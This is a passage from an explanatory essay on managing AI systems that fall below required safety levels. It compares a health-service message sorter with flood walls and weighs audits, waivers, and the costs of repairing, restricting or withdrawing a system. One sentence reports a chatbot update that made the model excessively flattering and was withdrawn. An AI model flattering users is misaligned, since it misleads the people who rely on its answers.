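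Weak enforcement made this worse. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. Illinois avoids part of the problem in its audits of large AI developers from 2028, because training compute and revenue are harder to dispute than the influence of a hiring tool.

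Gasiola and colleagues suggest asking companies for risk estimates under several interpretations of probability, so that a company can't submit only the most convenient one. They discuss using the upper end of the plausible range as one option. A company that has recorded 100 uses without harm might report a probability of zero, but the upper limit is 3% by the rule of three. With 3,000 harmless uses, that limit would fall to 0.1%, so a company would need good records to justify a lower tier.

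A justified waiver has an advantage over any form of reclassification because it keeps the shortfall on record. If an American agency gets a waiver for a high-impact AI system, the system stays in the high-impact tier and is still listed as lacking the required precautions, much as a flood wall below its minimum still lowers the percentage of English flood defences that meet theirs. If the agency instead argues that the system was never high-impact, the shortfall is no longer recorded.

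### Repair, restrict or withdraw

Once an organisation knows that a system is below its minimum, it can repair it, restrict its use or withdraw it.

| Response | Flood wall | Message sorter | Main cost while people depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Rebuild the weak stretch | Return to an earlier version, or adjust the model and test it again | Extra risk until the work is finished |
| Restrict | Inspect more often and add temporary barriers | Add a second human check, or let the model sort fewer kinds of message | Staff time and a slower service |
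| Withdraw | Stop maintaining the wall and move people away | Have nurses read every message in order of arrival | Loss of everything the system did well |

Suppose the health service discovers that its sorter misses 2% of urgent messages, twice the permitted rate. The sorter would miss 40 urgent messages a year instead of 20, causing an expected 0.2 serious harms instead of 0.1.

The easiest way to repair an AI system is to go back to an earlier version that passed its test. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update within days because the update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. A flood manager can't do this with a wall, and the health service can't either if it has no earlier version of its sorter. It would then have to adjust the system and collect 300 new urgent messages, which takes about eight weeks. Waiting that long adds about 0.015 expected serious harms,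 which might be acceptable if the test result is reliable and the adjustment works the first time.

The service could reduce the harm in the meantime by having a second nurse read the routine queue. If that nurse caught half of the urgent messages the first one missed, the expected harm would fall back to 0.1 a year, and the sorter would meet its limit with a 2% miss rate. Reading 98,000 messages at a minute each would take about 1,630 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. Eight weeks of this work at £30 an hour would cost about £7,500.

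Withdrawing the sorter could do the most harm, although it sounds like the safest response. With the faulty sorter, nurses catch 36 of the 40 missed messages in time. Each of the other four has a 5% chance of ending in serious harm, which gives the 0.2 serious harms a year. Suppose that under the old arrangement 100 of the 2,000 urgent messages reached a nurse too late. No further check would catch these, so at the same 5% chance they would cause five serious harms a year, 25 times as many as with the faulty sorter. The comparison would change if the fault could hide every urgent message at once, or if the service had kept enough nurses to read all its messages promptly.

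Restrictions can become permanent because they are often much cheaper than the alternatives. A second reader hired for eight weeks may still be there two years later, and extra inspections of a weak embankment can continue until the repair is funded. A repair deadline helps only if missing it has consequences.

The American rules make withdrawal the default, but an agency can get a waiver if complying would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The waiver is sensible for a system that nobody can safely switch off. But an agency that has lost its fallback by cutting the staff who used to do the work has a stronger case for a waiver than one that kept them.
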